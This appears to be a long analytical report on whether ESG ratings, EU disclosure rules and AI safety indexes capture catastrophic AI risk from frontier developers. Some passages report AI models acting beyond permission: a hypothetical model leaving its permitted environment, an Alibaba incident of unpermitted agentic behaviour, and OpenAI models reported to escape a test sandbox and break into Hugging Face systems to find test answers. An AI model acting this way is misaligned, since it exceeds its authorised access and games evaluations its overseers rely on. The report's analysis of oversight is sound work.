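In November 2025 the Commission proposed replacing the present system with three categories of fund. Negotiators for the Parliament and the member states reached a deal on 19 November 2026, according to Renew Europe's *Green finance reform* (2026), a statement from the political group of the Parliament's lead negotiator. Sustainability Online's *EU reaches agreement on new sustainability disclosure rules for financial products* (2026) gives the categories as "sustainable"; "transition", for funds investing in companies or projects on a credible path to sustainability; and "ESG basics", for funds that consider ESG criteria without meeting the conditions for the other two.

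The most detailed press account of the deal is *AB, finansal ürünlerde sürdürülebilirlik kurallarını sadeleştirecek*, from the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı. Under the deal, at least 70% of a fund's investments must fit its category's strategy, and only funds in a category may make ESG claims in their names and marketing. Funds sold only to professional investors can choose whether to follow the category rules. The Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, must still formally approve the deal. The rules will apply two years after publication, so the existing indicators will remain in use until at least the end of 2028.

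The deal abolishes the firm-level indicators, including the 0.06% in the example. Individual sustainable and transition funds will still report adverse impacts. The mandatory indicators that Anadolu Ajansı names are greenhouse gases for both categories, biodiversity for sustainable funds, and fossil fuels for transition funds. None of these would show how an AI model behaves. The Commission's proposal dropped adverse impact reporting altogether for ESG basics funds, according to *SFDR 2.0* by the law firm CMS.

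Violating the norms behind indicator 10 would also become grounds for exclusion. The Commission's proposal would require ESG basics funds to exclude companies that market index administrators find in violation of the UN Global Compact principles or the OECD Guidelines, according to the law firm Ashurst. The Council of the European Union's negotiating position, set out in *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), would apply this exclusion to all three fund categories, so a fund in any of them that now reports a 5% holding in a violator would have to sell it.

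The Council of the European Union defends the change by arguing that the indicators never became a robust or comparable way to prevent harm. The portfolio example supports that criticism, since two managers can report different figures for the same shares. A common exclusion also has real consequences for a company, unlike a percentage in an appendix. But the exclusion depends on somebody finding a violation. If index administrators rely on screens like MSCI's, the example company could stay in all three categories after events C and D, and readers would no longer have an indicator that prompts them to ask why.

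Critics had already objected to the treatment of social harm. Responsible Investor's comment article *SFDR 2.0 opens the door to social washing* argued that the Commission had drafted the human rights exclusion badly. Eurosif (2026), a European association for sustainable finance, complained in September that neither the Council nor the Parliament's economic committee had proposed criteria for funds with social objectives or kept the "do no significant harm" test in the sustainable category. The second omission matters for event D because the current test requires managers to consider harm to other objectives case by case, whereas an exclusion list covers only the companies and sectors it names.

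The Council of the European Union's June text would also let a holding count towards the 70% for ESG basics if its ESG rating is above the average for the fund's investment universe. In the earlier MSCI calculation, the example company scored 5.00 before the leak in event A and 4.15 afterwards. If the average were 4.5, the leak would stop the company from qualifying through its rating. Event D would probably leave the score unchanged, so the company would still qualify.

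Another gap concerns the asset managers themselves. The campaign group Frank Bold warned in *Why the Council's mandate on SFDR 2.0 is a huge step backwards* (2026) that much of the investment sector could escape meaningful sustainability reporting if firm-level SFDR disclosure ended and asset managers were also exempted from company reporting. The revised ESRS already exempt clients' investments, so once the firm-level indicators are gone, a manager might not have to publish anywhere how much of its clients' money is in companies that violate the norms.

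Officials may be able to add an AI indicator when they write the detailed rules. The Council's text calls for a new list of voluntary indicators that builds on the existing SFDR and ESRS ones. Neither set names AI, so the new list is unlikely to include an AI indicator unless somebody proposes one.

The EU Taxonomy, a list of activities that the EU classifies as environmentally sustainable, contains a test that in principle covers AI risk. An activity counts as aligned only if the company behind it meets "minimum safeguards", meaning procedures to follow the OECD Guidelines and the UN Guiding Principles. The Taxonomy includes data centres, so a developer might claim that its efficient data centre is aligned. The safeguards apply to the company's conduct as a whole, not just the data centre, and the Commission's advisers recommended in 2022 that inadequate human rights due diligence should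 be enough to fail them. A developer that ignored event D could therefore lose its data centre's aligned status. This is one of the few EU fund rules under which poor due diligence can count against a company before anyone is hurt. In practice, many investors check the safeguards using controversy data, which may show nothing wrong.

### What the ratings regulation lets a user see

Since 2 July 2026, the EU regulation on ESG rating providers has required raters to disclose much more about their methods. Each rater must publish on its website, among other things:

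- whether a rating measures financial risk to the company, the company's impact on the world, or both
- which topics it covers, and whether they correspond to those in the ESRS
- the weights of the environmental, social and governance parts, if it combines them
- whether the analysis looks backward or forward, and over what period
- whether the result is absolute or relative to other companies.

Subscribers and rated companies receive more detail on the indicators and their weights.

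For catastrophic AI risk, the most useful disclosure is whether a rating measures financial risk to the company, the company's impact on others, or both. Users can then see that MSCI's rating concerns the first and ISS's Corporate Rating considers both, so they don't mistake an MSCI letter grade for a measure of public safety. Disclosing the time period also helps, because a rater that looks only at past events is unlikely to count a warning like the one in event D.

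The omission of AI from a rating is harder to discover because raters must list the topics they cover but not those they leave out. A user who sees "product safety" can't tell whether it includes tests of AI models. The comparison with the ESRS doesn't help because those standards have no AI topic, so a rating could cover every ESRS topic and still give no weight to loss of control over AI.

The one thing the regulation requires raters to disclose about AI is their own use of it to collect data or produce ratings. A user of a rating might learn that a language model helped to score a developer, but not whether the developer's own models affected the score. Subscribers can look for the answer in the list of indicators, but someone choosing a fund for their savings will usually have only the fund's own documents, which the SFDR reform will cut to two pages.

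## Adding surveys, investor frameworks and safety indexes made for AI

An analyst who finds nothing about AI in a company's ESG rating can turn to sources made specifically for AI. Some count what companies disclose, one gives investors questions to ask, and a few grade the developers of the most capable models. In general, the more companies a source covers, the less it contains about loss of control.

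### Counting what companies disclose

The largest count comes from the AI Company Data Initiative, which the Thomson Reuters Foundation runs with UNESCO. Their report *Responsible AI in practice* (2026) covers 2,972 companies in 11 sectors. About 44% publicly described an AI strategy, and 40% reported oversight of AI by the board or one of its committees, compared with 8% in ISS's count of US companies. Only 12.4% reported a policy to ensure human oversight of AI systems, and 72% reported no AI impact assessment of any kind. Fowler's figure of 48% for AI strategies comes from a smaller sample in the same project, so the lower figure here isn't a sign of decline.

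A large language model did most of the reading of annual reports, ESG reports, policies and web pages. It filled in an answer only where a document gave explicit evidence, so the 72% includes companies that assess their AI's impacts but don't publish that they do. Analysts checked at least 10% of the sample, and companies could correct or add to their answers.

The project selected more companies from sectors where it expected AI to pose the greatest risks to workers and human rights. Within each sector, it favoured companies with high market values and many employees. This is a sensible way to study effects on workers, but it could leave out a developer that has powerful models and a small staff.

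The survey covers strategy and governance, procurement, legal accountability, data privacy and bias, human oversight and internal controls, environmental impact, effects on the workforce, and diversity. No area is named for dangerous capabilities, misuse or loss of control. The project also helps its investor members examine how companies report AI incidents. An analyst might learn from the project that the example company has a reporting procedure, but not that event D had gone through it. The Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO argue that many of the most immediate harms come from how ordinary companies use AI. That is a good reason for investors with a portfolio of banks and retailers to ask about training and oversight first.

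Allison-Hope, Beech and Bell, in *Disclosure of AI-related impacts, risks, and opportunities*, a November 2025 analysis for the non-profit Partnership on AI, examined 25 technology companies and 25 others. They read more than 200 financial, sustainability and AI reports and left out web pages and publicity. Several of their topics come close to the example company's events:

| Topic | All 50 companies | Technology | Other | Closest event |
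|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy, data protection and security | 68% | 80% | 56% | A |
| Fairness and bias | 64% | 80% | 48% | B |
| Risks and opportunities from customers' use of AI | 30% | 44% | 16% | C |
| Global or national security | 6% | 12% | 0% | C |
| Accuracy, reliability and robustness | 54% | 68% | 40% | D, at a stretch |

The 12% for security is three technology companies. No topic in the charts concerns dangerous capabilities, misuse or loss of control. A company could mention event D under reliability, but it would get the same credit as a company that wrote that chatbots sometimes make mistakes.

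Like the *Decoding AI Disclosure* studies, the analysis records whether a disclosure exists and does not grade its quality. Allison-Hope and colleagues gave companies the benefit of the doubt in borderline cases. They don't plan to repeat the exercise, and they withheld the companies' names, so an analyst can't look up a particular developer.

Allison-Hope and colleagues found that formal reports sometimes mention a company's model cards, the documents that describe a model and its test results, but leave out what the cards contain. A developer could therefore disclose event D in a model card, and an investor who read only the annual report would miss it. The researchers also found that companies scatter their AI disclosures, with risks mostly in the "risk factors" section of financial reports, the board's role in proxy statements, and details of management in sustainability reports.

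### Questions an investor can ask

Alphinity, an Australian investment manager, and CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, wrote a framework to help investors find out what an individual company does, which industry-wide percentages don't show. Their report, *The intersection of Responsible AI and ESG* (2024), draws on interviews with 28 listed companies, 60% of them Australian, and on desk research into 25 more. Of the companies interviewed, 40% had an internal policy on responsible AI but only 10% shared one publicly, so investors can learn things by asking that they wouldn't find in public documents. But about a third of the companies Alphinity and CSIRO invited declined an interview, some because they worried about market sensitivity.

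The framework has three parts, which an investor can use separately:

- **Uses of AI.** The investor identifies which of 27 uses, spread over nine industries, apply to the company. Each use gets a high, medium or low rating based on its regulatory risk, its environmental and social effects, and whether it could affect a single industry or the wider economy.
- **Governance.** The company gets one point for each of ten indicators. They include board responsibility, a director with strong technology experience, a public policy, rules for sensitive uses, and internal tracking of AI incidents. A score of 0 to 3 is weak, 4 to 7 moderate and 8 to 10 strong.
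- **Detailed questions.** The investor chooses from 42 questions under Australia's eight AI ethics principles and scores each answer from 0 to 5, usually after talking to the company's experts.

In Alphinity and CSIRO's worked example, a consumer company that has no public AI policy and doesn't track AI incidents scores 5 out of 10 for governance. The investor then asks about four of the ethics principles and rates the company weak on privacy and on the wellbeing of people and the environment. Finally, the investor makes four requests of the company, including that it publish a policy and assess the social impact of its AI.

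The example company's events would give these results:

| Event | Uses of AI | Governance score | Most relevant detailed questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: leaked conversations | Privacy counts among the social effects | No change | Protection against attacks; number of security incidents involving AI |
| B: discriminatory hiring | High regulatory risk, because CV scanning is one of the framework's examples | No change | Safeguards against biased data; a complaints process for outsiders |
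| C: attack using the model | Depends on which use the analyst assesses | No change | Effects on society beyond the user; reporting of serious incidents |
| D: model acting outside its limits | Possibly "not determined" | No change, or a point gained for tracking the event | Independent evaluation of the model; reporting of serious incidents |

The first part suits a bank with a credit-scoring system better than the example company, whose general-purpose model has no fixed use to rate. The regulatory categories in this part come from the EU AI Act's rules on particular uses, plus "not determined". They omit the Act's separate rules for models with systemic risk.

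The governance score has the same weakness as ISS's AI questions, because it records arrangements and none of the events lowers it. All ten indicators count equally, so a developer that tracks no incidents can still score 9, which is "strong". However, a developer that logs event D and tells its managers meets the incident indicator, unlike one that ignores the event. MSCI's ordinary rating gives no credit for this.

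Event D fits best under the detailed questions. One is whether independent experts evaluate the company's models, particularly any foundation model (a large model on which others build products). Another is whether the company has a system for telling authorities and communities about serious incidents. Neither question mentions loss of control, so the investor has to raise it. The investor can also give a lower score if event C harmed 200,000 people instead of 200, but the framework doesn't require this, and the score can't go below 0.

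Alphinity and CSIRO suggest that a strong ESG record can serve as a proxy for good AI management, reasoning that companies that think carefully about their effects on people will do the same with a new technology. That may be true of a retailer, but it is an unsafe assumption for a model developer, whose ESG ratings can stay the same after event D. The evidence also comes largely from companies that were willing to talk, which probably manage AI better than those that refused.

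### Grading the developers

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades leading AI developers twice a year. The fourth edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026) appeared in July and covers nine companies. The institute's staff collected mostly public evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six areas, and five of the companies also answered a survey.

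Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the governance researcher Robert Trager, then graded the companies in the areas they knew best. The institute averaged their grades within each area and then averaged the six area scores. Scores run from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
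|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
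| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

"Existential safety" means preparation for extreme risks from AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. It is the weakest area, with no grade above D+. Reviewers credited the three leading companies for their research and for supporting outside researchers, but found that none had an explicit safety strategy.

Event D would affect at least four of the six areas. Risk assessment includes tests for dangerous capabilities such as autonomous replication, in which a model copies itself without human help. Existential safety includes the controls a company uses to detect and stop misbehaving models during internal use. Information sharing includes reports of serious incidents to governments. Current harms includes publicly reported incidents of "serious potential or actual harm", so event D could count there even though it has no victims.

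The index contains a precedent for event D. Reviewers considered an incident at Alibaba Cloud that involved "agentic behaviors without permission" and credited the company with addressing it properly. They judged both the behaviour and the company's response, which is more informative than MSCI's "minimal" rating for harm that hasn't happened yet.

Of the other three events, event A relates to the index's indicator for user privacy, and event B to its benchmarks that include fairness. Event C would count as a major incident. It also relates to human uplift trials, the index's term for controlled experiments on how much a model helps people do harm. According to the Future of Life Institute, no company had run such trials on the flagship models the institute assessed.

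The index still averages scores across areas, and existential safety makes up only a sixth of the overall score. If Anthropic's score in that area fell to zero, its overall score would drop by less than 0.3 and its grade would remain C+. An investor who cares about event D should therefore look at the scores for separate areas before the overall grade.

SaferAI, a French non-profit, rates only developers' safety frameworks, which set out the severe risks they will test for and what they will do about them. According to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), SaferAI scores each framework on 65 criteria, from 0% if it doesn't mention the matter to 100% for exemplary practice. In July 2025 Anthropic scored 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%, and SaferAI rated none better than "weak". It updated its ratings in July 2026, so the 2025 scores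 are mainly useful for comparison over time.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses twelve developers, also against 65 criteria, which it adapts from risk management in fields such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. It gives its reasoning and suggests improvements for all 780 combinations of developer and criterion, so an analyst can look up why a developer scored badly on a particular criterion.

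Event D wouldn't change a score that depends on the text of a framework, but an analyst can compare that text with the company's conduct. If the example company had promised to delay any model that left its permitted environment and then released this one anyway, an investor could raise the broken promise with the board without first settling how likely a catastrophe is.

Such promises can also change. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if they approached certain limits. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interprets this as a voluntary system eroding before governments have built a lasting replacement. An analyst should save a copy of each framework, because next year's online version may commit the company to less.

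### How far to trust the grades

The safety index covers only nine companies, while MSCI rates thousands, and most funds will own few of the nine. This narrow coverage matters much less for catastrophic risk than for biased hiring. Only a few companies build the most capable models, but the harm from biased hiring depends on thousands of employers that no safety index covers.

The grades also depend on reviewers' judgement. The institute sets no fixed weights for its indicators and keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so outsiders can't recalculate the results. Reviewers can interpret missing information differently. When they assessed governance at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some found little to evaluate, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers.

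A formula would be easier to check, but it can be consistently wrong, as MSCI's is for predicted deaths. An expert reviewer can give a worse grade when the predicted harm is much larger. The institute publishes the evidence the reviewers used with the grades, so readers can examine it.

The Future of Life Institute openly states in its two-page summary that it wants to create "reputational pressure" for higher standards, so some critics will object that it has a cause to promote. Two of the 37 indicators reflect that cause more than they reflect a company's safety. One is whether the company answered the institute's own survey, and the other is whether the company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable. A careful developer could reasonably decline to do either. If reviewers weighted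 all the indicators within an area equally, these two would make up about 3% of the overall grade, too little to explain the large gaps between companies.

Several reviewers also have public positions. Sneha Revanur, for example, leads Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation. But MSCI and ISS have a financial interest because they sell their ratings, while the institute gives its index away. The institute's aims are a reason to check its evidence, especially where a grade depends on what a company said about policy, but a well-documented incident still deserves attention.

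Much of the evidence comes from the companies themselves, which is the hardest limitation to overcome. The institute can't verify their claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It doesn't grade how well companies protect their model weights, because they rarely disclose that information. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that the scores don't certify how safely individual models perform in production. An F may mean that a company is careless or that it publishes very little, and either gives an investor reason to ask questions.

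### One day on one developer

An analyst with a single day should spend most of it on documents about the company itself. This order puts the sources most likely to contain something like event D first:

1. **Half an hour: the business.** Check whether the company builds general-purpose models or only uses other companies' AI. If it only uses them, begin with the Alphinity and CSIRO list of uses and spend the time saved on privacy, bias and effects on workers.
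2. **Two hours: the AI Safety Index.** Read the evidence on the company's incidents, internal controls and reporting to governments, and then its grades in each area. If the index doesn't cover the company, use the 37 indicators as a checklist.
3. **Two hours: the safety framework and latest model card.** Compare the test results with the limits the company set for itself. Look for tests in which the model exceeded its permissions, and for what the company did next.
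4. **An hour and a half: the formal reports.** Search the risk factors, proxy statement and sustainability report for the same events. If the model card describes a serious test result and the annual report doesn't, ask why the company considered it immaterial.
5. **Half an hour: governance.** Score the ten Alphinity and CSIRO indicators and note which answers rest only on the company's word.
6. **An hour: a letter to the company.** Ask how often its models exceeded their limits in tests, how soon the board heard, who outside the company checked the results, and whether the findings ever delayed a release.

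The analyst doesn't need the survey percentages until they have to show a company that its peers disclose more. The analyst writes the letter last because its questions depend on what they have read. If a developer has published a bad test result, the analyst should ask what it changed afterwards, but if it has published no results, the analyst should first ask whether it ran the tests.

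## Judging whether ESG ratings should count catastrophic AI risk

An analyst can spend a day collecting evidence about one AI developer, but many funds will see only the developer's rating. Whether that rating should include catastrophic risk depends partly on whose losses it measures.

### How much shareholders can lose

Suppose a developer is worth $2 trillion and has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $50 trillion of damage. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. The expected loss to the world is $50 trillion ÷ 1,000, or $50 billion a year. Shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth, so their expected loss is at most $2 trillion ÷ 1,000, or $2 billion a year. A rating that measured the shareholders' risk perfectly would count at most 4% of the expected loss to the world. If the damage were $100 trillion, the share would be at most 2%.

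An expected loss of 0.1% of the company's value a year would hardly stand out among ordinary share price movements. Lawsuits can't make the company bear the full cost of the harm either, because a bankrupt developer can't pay its victims $50 trillion. Armour and Gordon, in *Systemic Harms and Shareholder Value*, make a similar point about large banks, whose failures do more damage than courts can make them pay for.

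MSCI doesn't calculate expected losses in this way. It weights Key Issues partly by how much harm an industry does, which it treats as a guide to future costs, so it could give catastrophe more weight than $2 billion would justify. But the more strictly a rater keeps to one company's financial risk, the less of the catastrophe it can count.

### Investors who own the whole market

Some investors would also suffer through their other holdings. Hawley and Williams (1997), in *The Emergence of Fiduciary Capitalism*, observed that by the 1990s pension funds, mutual funds and similar institutions owned over half the shares of the 1,000 largest US companies. An institution with a substantial stake in virtually every company is called a "universal owner". Hawley (2011), in *Towards a Fiduciary Capitalism Perspective on Business Ethics*, argues that a universal owner's long-term interests largely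 coincide with those of the whole economy. Such an investor may end up poorer if one company profits by damaging the others.

Gordon (2022), in *Systematic Stewardship*, bases a similar argument on standard investment theory. Some risks affect one company and largely cancel out in a diversified portfolio. If Burger King improves its restaurants and takes customers from McDonald's, an index fund that owns both gains little. Systematic risks affect the whole portfolio, so diversification can't remove them. Gordon therefore argues that index fund managers should concentrate on systematic risks, and suggests climate change, financial instability and, more tentatively, social instability as examples.

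AI isn't on that list, but Gordon's banking example fits a model developer. No oil company can cause a climate shock alone, whereas the failure of one bank, Lehman Brothers, harmed the whole economy. An AI catastrophe could also start at one company, so its shareholders would be voting at the company that creates the danger.

Suppose also that $20 trillion of the damage falls on other listed companies and that an investor owns 5% of every listed company. The developer could halve the chance of catastrophe with a safety programme costing $5 billion a year.

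| Who counts the loss | Expected loss per year | Gain from halving the chance | Share of the programme's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's shareholders | At most $2 billion | At most $1 billion | $5 billion |
| The investor with 5% of every company | $1.1 billion | $550 million | $250 million |
| The world | $50 billion | $25 billion | $5 billion |

Someone who owned only the developer's shares would reject the programme, while the universal owner would want it. Even the universal owner's calculation omits most of the harm, because $30 trillion of it falls on people, governments and private companies. Gordon acknowledges this limit and adds that share ownership is very unequal, so a portfolio represents the public poorly.

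A few investors already reason this way about AI. Railpen, a UK pension investor, describes the issues as system-wide and has committed to monitoring longer-term developments. It recognises that improving its own approach won't be enough to achieve the change universal owners need.

### Rivals, duties and fees

Kahan and Rock (2023), in *Systemic Stewardship with Tradeoffs*, doubt that universal owners will make one company sacrifice its profits for the rest of the portfolio. They test this with an example from Condon (2021), in *Externalities and the Common Owner*, in which the asset manager BlackRock makes ExxonMobil and Chevron cut their emissions by 40%. BlackRock's stakes in the two companies lose $6.3 billion in value, but it avoids $9.7 billion of climate damage to its portfolio, a net gain of $3.4 billion.

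The gain disappears if other producers replace more than 35% of the reduction. Kahan and Rock cite a substitution estimate of about 50%, at which BlackRock would lose roughly $1.5 billion. AI developers also have rivals. If the safety programme delayed a release and less careful private developers took the customers, the total danger might fall by only a fifth, and the universal owner would gain $220 million but lose $250 million. Rivals matter less for precautions that don't delay the product, such as better security for model weights.

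Fiduciary duty is another obstacle. Under US corporate law, directors are expected to increase the value of their own company, and an asset manager owes duties to each client separately. A manager might run both an index fund and a technology fund with a fifth of its money in the developer. The safety programme would help the index fund's clients at the expense of the technology fund's clients.

In a reply also called *Systematic Stewardship*, Gordon (2023) argues that law and practice have already moved beyond this focus on single companies. Large investors, for example, apply the same voting rules across their portfolios even when an exception would suit one company better. Gordon seems right that shareholders have considerable freedom in how they vote, but that doesn't settle the conflict between a manager's clients. Politics adds to the difficulty in the US, where, according to *AI Stewardship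 in Motion* (2026), scrutiny of ESG, narrow readings of fiduciary duty and the lack of federal AI rules hold investors back.

These duties restrict how managers use a rating more than what a rater may publish. In Institutional Investor's *AI Diligence Question Every Asset Owner Should Be Asking*, Angelo Calvello argues that ignoring frontier AI safety could itself breach fiduciary duty, because the risk is foreseeable and material. His argument doesn't require sacrificing one company for another, since a serious failure could also hurt the developer's own shareholders.

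Asset managers also have weak incentives because they earn fees, not the portfolio's gains. In the illustration, the universal owner gains a net $300 million, but a manager charging 0.1% would earn only about $300,000 from that, enough to pay perhaps one or two specialists. Kahan and Rock accept that the largest managers could still find such gains worthwhile, and that they have better incentives than an investor who owns only the company causing the harm.

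### Catastrophes that no portfolio survives

Owning the whole market raises the limit on an investor's loss but doesn't remove it. A universal owner loses its entire portfolio if every company is destroyed, whether the survivors rebuild the economy or there are no survivors. The financial loss is the same in both cases, although the second is incomparably worse. One reason, given in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), is that humanity can't learn from the mistake and build better safeguards after an existential catastrophe.

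Investors also couldn't use a rating to escape such a loss, because selling the developer's shares would pass them to another owner and leave the rest of the portfolio exposed. A rating would be useful only beforehand, to help investors decide how to vote and what to ask the developer.

Investors should not ignore extinction just because nobody would be left to collect or lose money, since pensioners want to be alive to spend their pensions. But this is a reason to care about people's lives, so a rater that counts it should say that its rating measures impact as well as financial risk. In *Financing Our Final Hour*, Kemp, Belfield and colleagues (2024) similarly give investors ethical and political reasons for managing global risks, alongside legal and economic ones.

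### What a rater would measure

Even a rater that wanted to include catastrophe would need something to measure. Raters already disagree about more familiar subjects. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022), in *Aggregate Confusion*, compared six of them, including MSCI and Sustainalytics, by sorting their indicators into common categories. Berg and colleagues then divided the disagreement into three parts:

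| Source of disagreement | Share | What it would mean for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | 56% | One rater counts model escapes in tests, while another checks for a safety policy |
| Scope | 38% | One rater includes loss of control and another leaves it out |
| Weight | 6% | Both include it, but one gives it more influence on the final score |

If every ESG rater started counting loss of control over AI, they would agree on including it but could still measure it in incompatible ways. Whether catastrophic risk should have a weight of 5% or 20% would probably matter less than those differences in measurement.

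Berg and colleagues also found a "rater effect", in which a rater's overall view of a company influences its scores in specific categories. A developer with an excellent record on emissions and staff relations might therefore get a generous score for AI safety. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) warn that requiring all raters to use one method would lock in an imperfect measure and make it easier for companies to manipulate. Despite the disagreement between raters, they still find useful information in existing scores, especially about stock returns.

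The lack of a loss record is harder to overcome. Suppose ten developers work for ten years without a catastrophe. The chance of that is about 90% if each developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing one each year, and about 99% if the annual chance is 1 in 10,000. That record therefore does little to distinguish the two risk levels, even though the expected damage differs tenfold.

Smaller incidents offer some evidence. Calvello reports that in July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped a restricted test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, looking for answers to the test. A rater could record how far the models got, how quickly OpenAI noticed and what it changed. But the rater couldn't estimate the probability of catastrophe from those facts without an agreed theory connecting the two.

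Shared definitions would at least help raters count the same things. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, defines a "critical safety incident" to include loss of control of a frontier model and unauthorised access to its weights. Raters could adopt these categories even if the bill never became law.

Another problem, which raters could fix themselves, is that they grade companies against their peers. MSCI counts "industry-relative scoring" among its competitive advantages. But if most developers had a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, a developer with a 1 in 2,000 chance could get an excellent grade while still imposing an expected loss of $25 billion a year on everyone else. A score for catastrophic risk needs fixed criteria, like those in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, so that a developer can't score well merely because its rivals are worse.

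### Why a rater shouldn't act as the regulator

Unlike some regulators, a commercial rater has no power to demand documents, inspect laboratories or block a release. Its paying customers may also want things other than accuracy.

*The Traffic Light Effect in ESG Ratings*, a 2026 working paper by Florian Berg and three co-authors, gives some grounds for this worry. It argues that MSCI holds ratings steady partly to spare clients the cost of trading. According to MIT Sloan's *Study suggests MSCI's ESG ratings favor stability over frequent updates* (2026), the researchers examined MSCI's monthly ratings from 2014 to 2022 and compared the actual scores with scores they reconstructed from MSCI's published rules. Only the actual scores bunched just short of the boundaries where a letter rating would change, which led the researchers to attribute the bunching to MSCI's review committees.

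They also tested whether MSCI was following other raters. One competitor rewrote its past scores in 2020, and MSCI's adjustments matched the scores that existed when it made each decision, not the rewritten ones.

MSCI replies that the researchers couldn't fully reproduce its scores, partly because they didn't account for a 2020 update to its method. It also points to a smooth distribution of scores across 9,052 issuers in April 2026. That is good evidence about MSCI's current ratings but can't settle what happened before 2023, especially since MSCI says it dealt with historical patterns "where" they occurred, which leaves open whether any did. The researchers treat letter changes in 24.3% of reassessed company-years as a sign of suppression, while MSCI says a similar rate, at least 25% of ratings a year, is inconsistent with suppression.

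The financial evidence is also open to interpretation. MIT Sloan reports that shares fell by an average of 2.8% in the year after a downgrade, but not after a downgrade that a committee had apparently suppressed. The researchers think investors missed a warning when a downgrade was suppressed. But the downgrade itself may have caused the fall by making funds sell. *The economic impact of ESG ratings* (Berg, Heeb and Kölbel, 2024) found that fund managers seem to use ratings mainly to comply with their ESG mandates.

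For AI, even an honest preference for stable ratings could be dangerous. If a test showed that a model was escaping its controls, investors would need to know immediately, even if the news forced thousands of funds to trade. A rater's decisions can also move money even when companies have done nothing new. *How Methodological Changes in ESG Ratings Influence Investors* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) describes a study in which individual investors responded strongly to changes in a rater's method.

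There is also a democratic objection. Venner criticises universal-owner pressure as a way of influencing policy when legislation proves too difficult. Elected governments should decide how much catastrophic risk a developer may impose on the public, and a data vendor's threshold shouldn't replace that decision.

However, governments don't yet have a finished standard to give raters. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Markup Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of OpenAI's proposal for regulation, finds that policymakers would still have to build most of the measurement methods, thresholds and assessor institutions. Until they do, raters can report what is known about a developer's precautions without declaring any level of danger acceptable.

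### What the climate comparison shows

Investors once lacked comparable climate data too. Friedman (2026) recalls in *How Many AI Regulators Has the Pope?* that a coalition of institutional investors started the Carbon Disclosure Project to get it, and that thousands of companies now use its standard. Carbon Emissions is one of MSCI's Key Issues. This history shows that investors can help make it routine to measure a neglected harm.

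Climate raters had a great advantage, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage to the climate whoever emits it. Researchers can also check a carbon rating against later emissions. *Environmental ratings and stock returns* (2026) found that changes in carbon ratings predicted changes in emissions. Model escapes have no common unit like the tonne, because one might involve reading a harmless file and another copying the model to an outside server.

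Climate raters can score a company's emissions without calculating the probability that civilisation will collapse. Similarly, an AI rater could score the strength of a developer's controls without first determining how likely AI is to cause human extinction.

Measuring a harm doesn't guarantee that companies will reduce it, though. Berg, Heeb and Kölbel found that rating changes had no significant effect on companies' later capital spending, and that companies adjusted their ESG practices only in governance. Altiorem's *The Real Tragedy of the Horizon* (2025) argues that the financial sector lacks the tools and mandate to coordinate the response to climate change. It probably lacks them for AI too, and a company might seek a better score by adding a board committee without changing its model.

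### Proposals from 2026

Friedman wants large asset owners to form a "capital compact" and treat existential risk as a binding category in their investment decisions. Members would agree on metrics, such as independent safety audits and human oversight of critical decisions, and require their asset managers to report on them. A non-profit would anonymise the data and publish benchmarks. Companies in high-risk fields would have to undergo audits before members invested in them.

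The proposal deals reasonably well with the lack of an agreed measure, because auditors can check precautions without estimating the probability of a catastrophe. But Friedman goes too far in calling existential risk "specific" and "quantifiable". He models the non-profit on the Insurance Services Office, which US insurers created in 1971 to pool their loss data. Those insurers had real claims to pool, whereas the compact could pool only incidents and near misses, because it would have no record of catastrophes.

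Benchmarks would let each investor compare its exposure with that of its peers, but all of them could be heavily exposed. Required audits are better because a developer must pass them regardless of how its rivals perform. The compact would also act partly as a regulator by denying capital to companies that didn't comply. A common condition for access to capital looks a lot like coordination, though Friedman sees no antitrust risk because members would share data and not coordinate their portfolios.

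IR Impact's *Why companies and investors need AI performance scorings* (2026) models AI performance scores on credit ratings. In the panic of 1873, 36% of US corporate bonds defaulted, and in 1909 John Moody began rating railroad bonds. The comparison works better for ordinary business performance than for catastrophic risk, because bond raters can check their grades against defaults, but checking grades for catastrophic AI risk in the same way would mean waiting for catastrophes to happen.

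Calvello's proposal is more modest and easier to carry out. He suggests that investors ask what controls a company has, who outside it can verify them, how quickly the fund would learn of a failure, and whether anyone has ever used the authority to halt deployment. The answers don't produce a score, and private companies may refuse to give them, but investors can ask the questions without a loss record or a comparison with peers.

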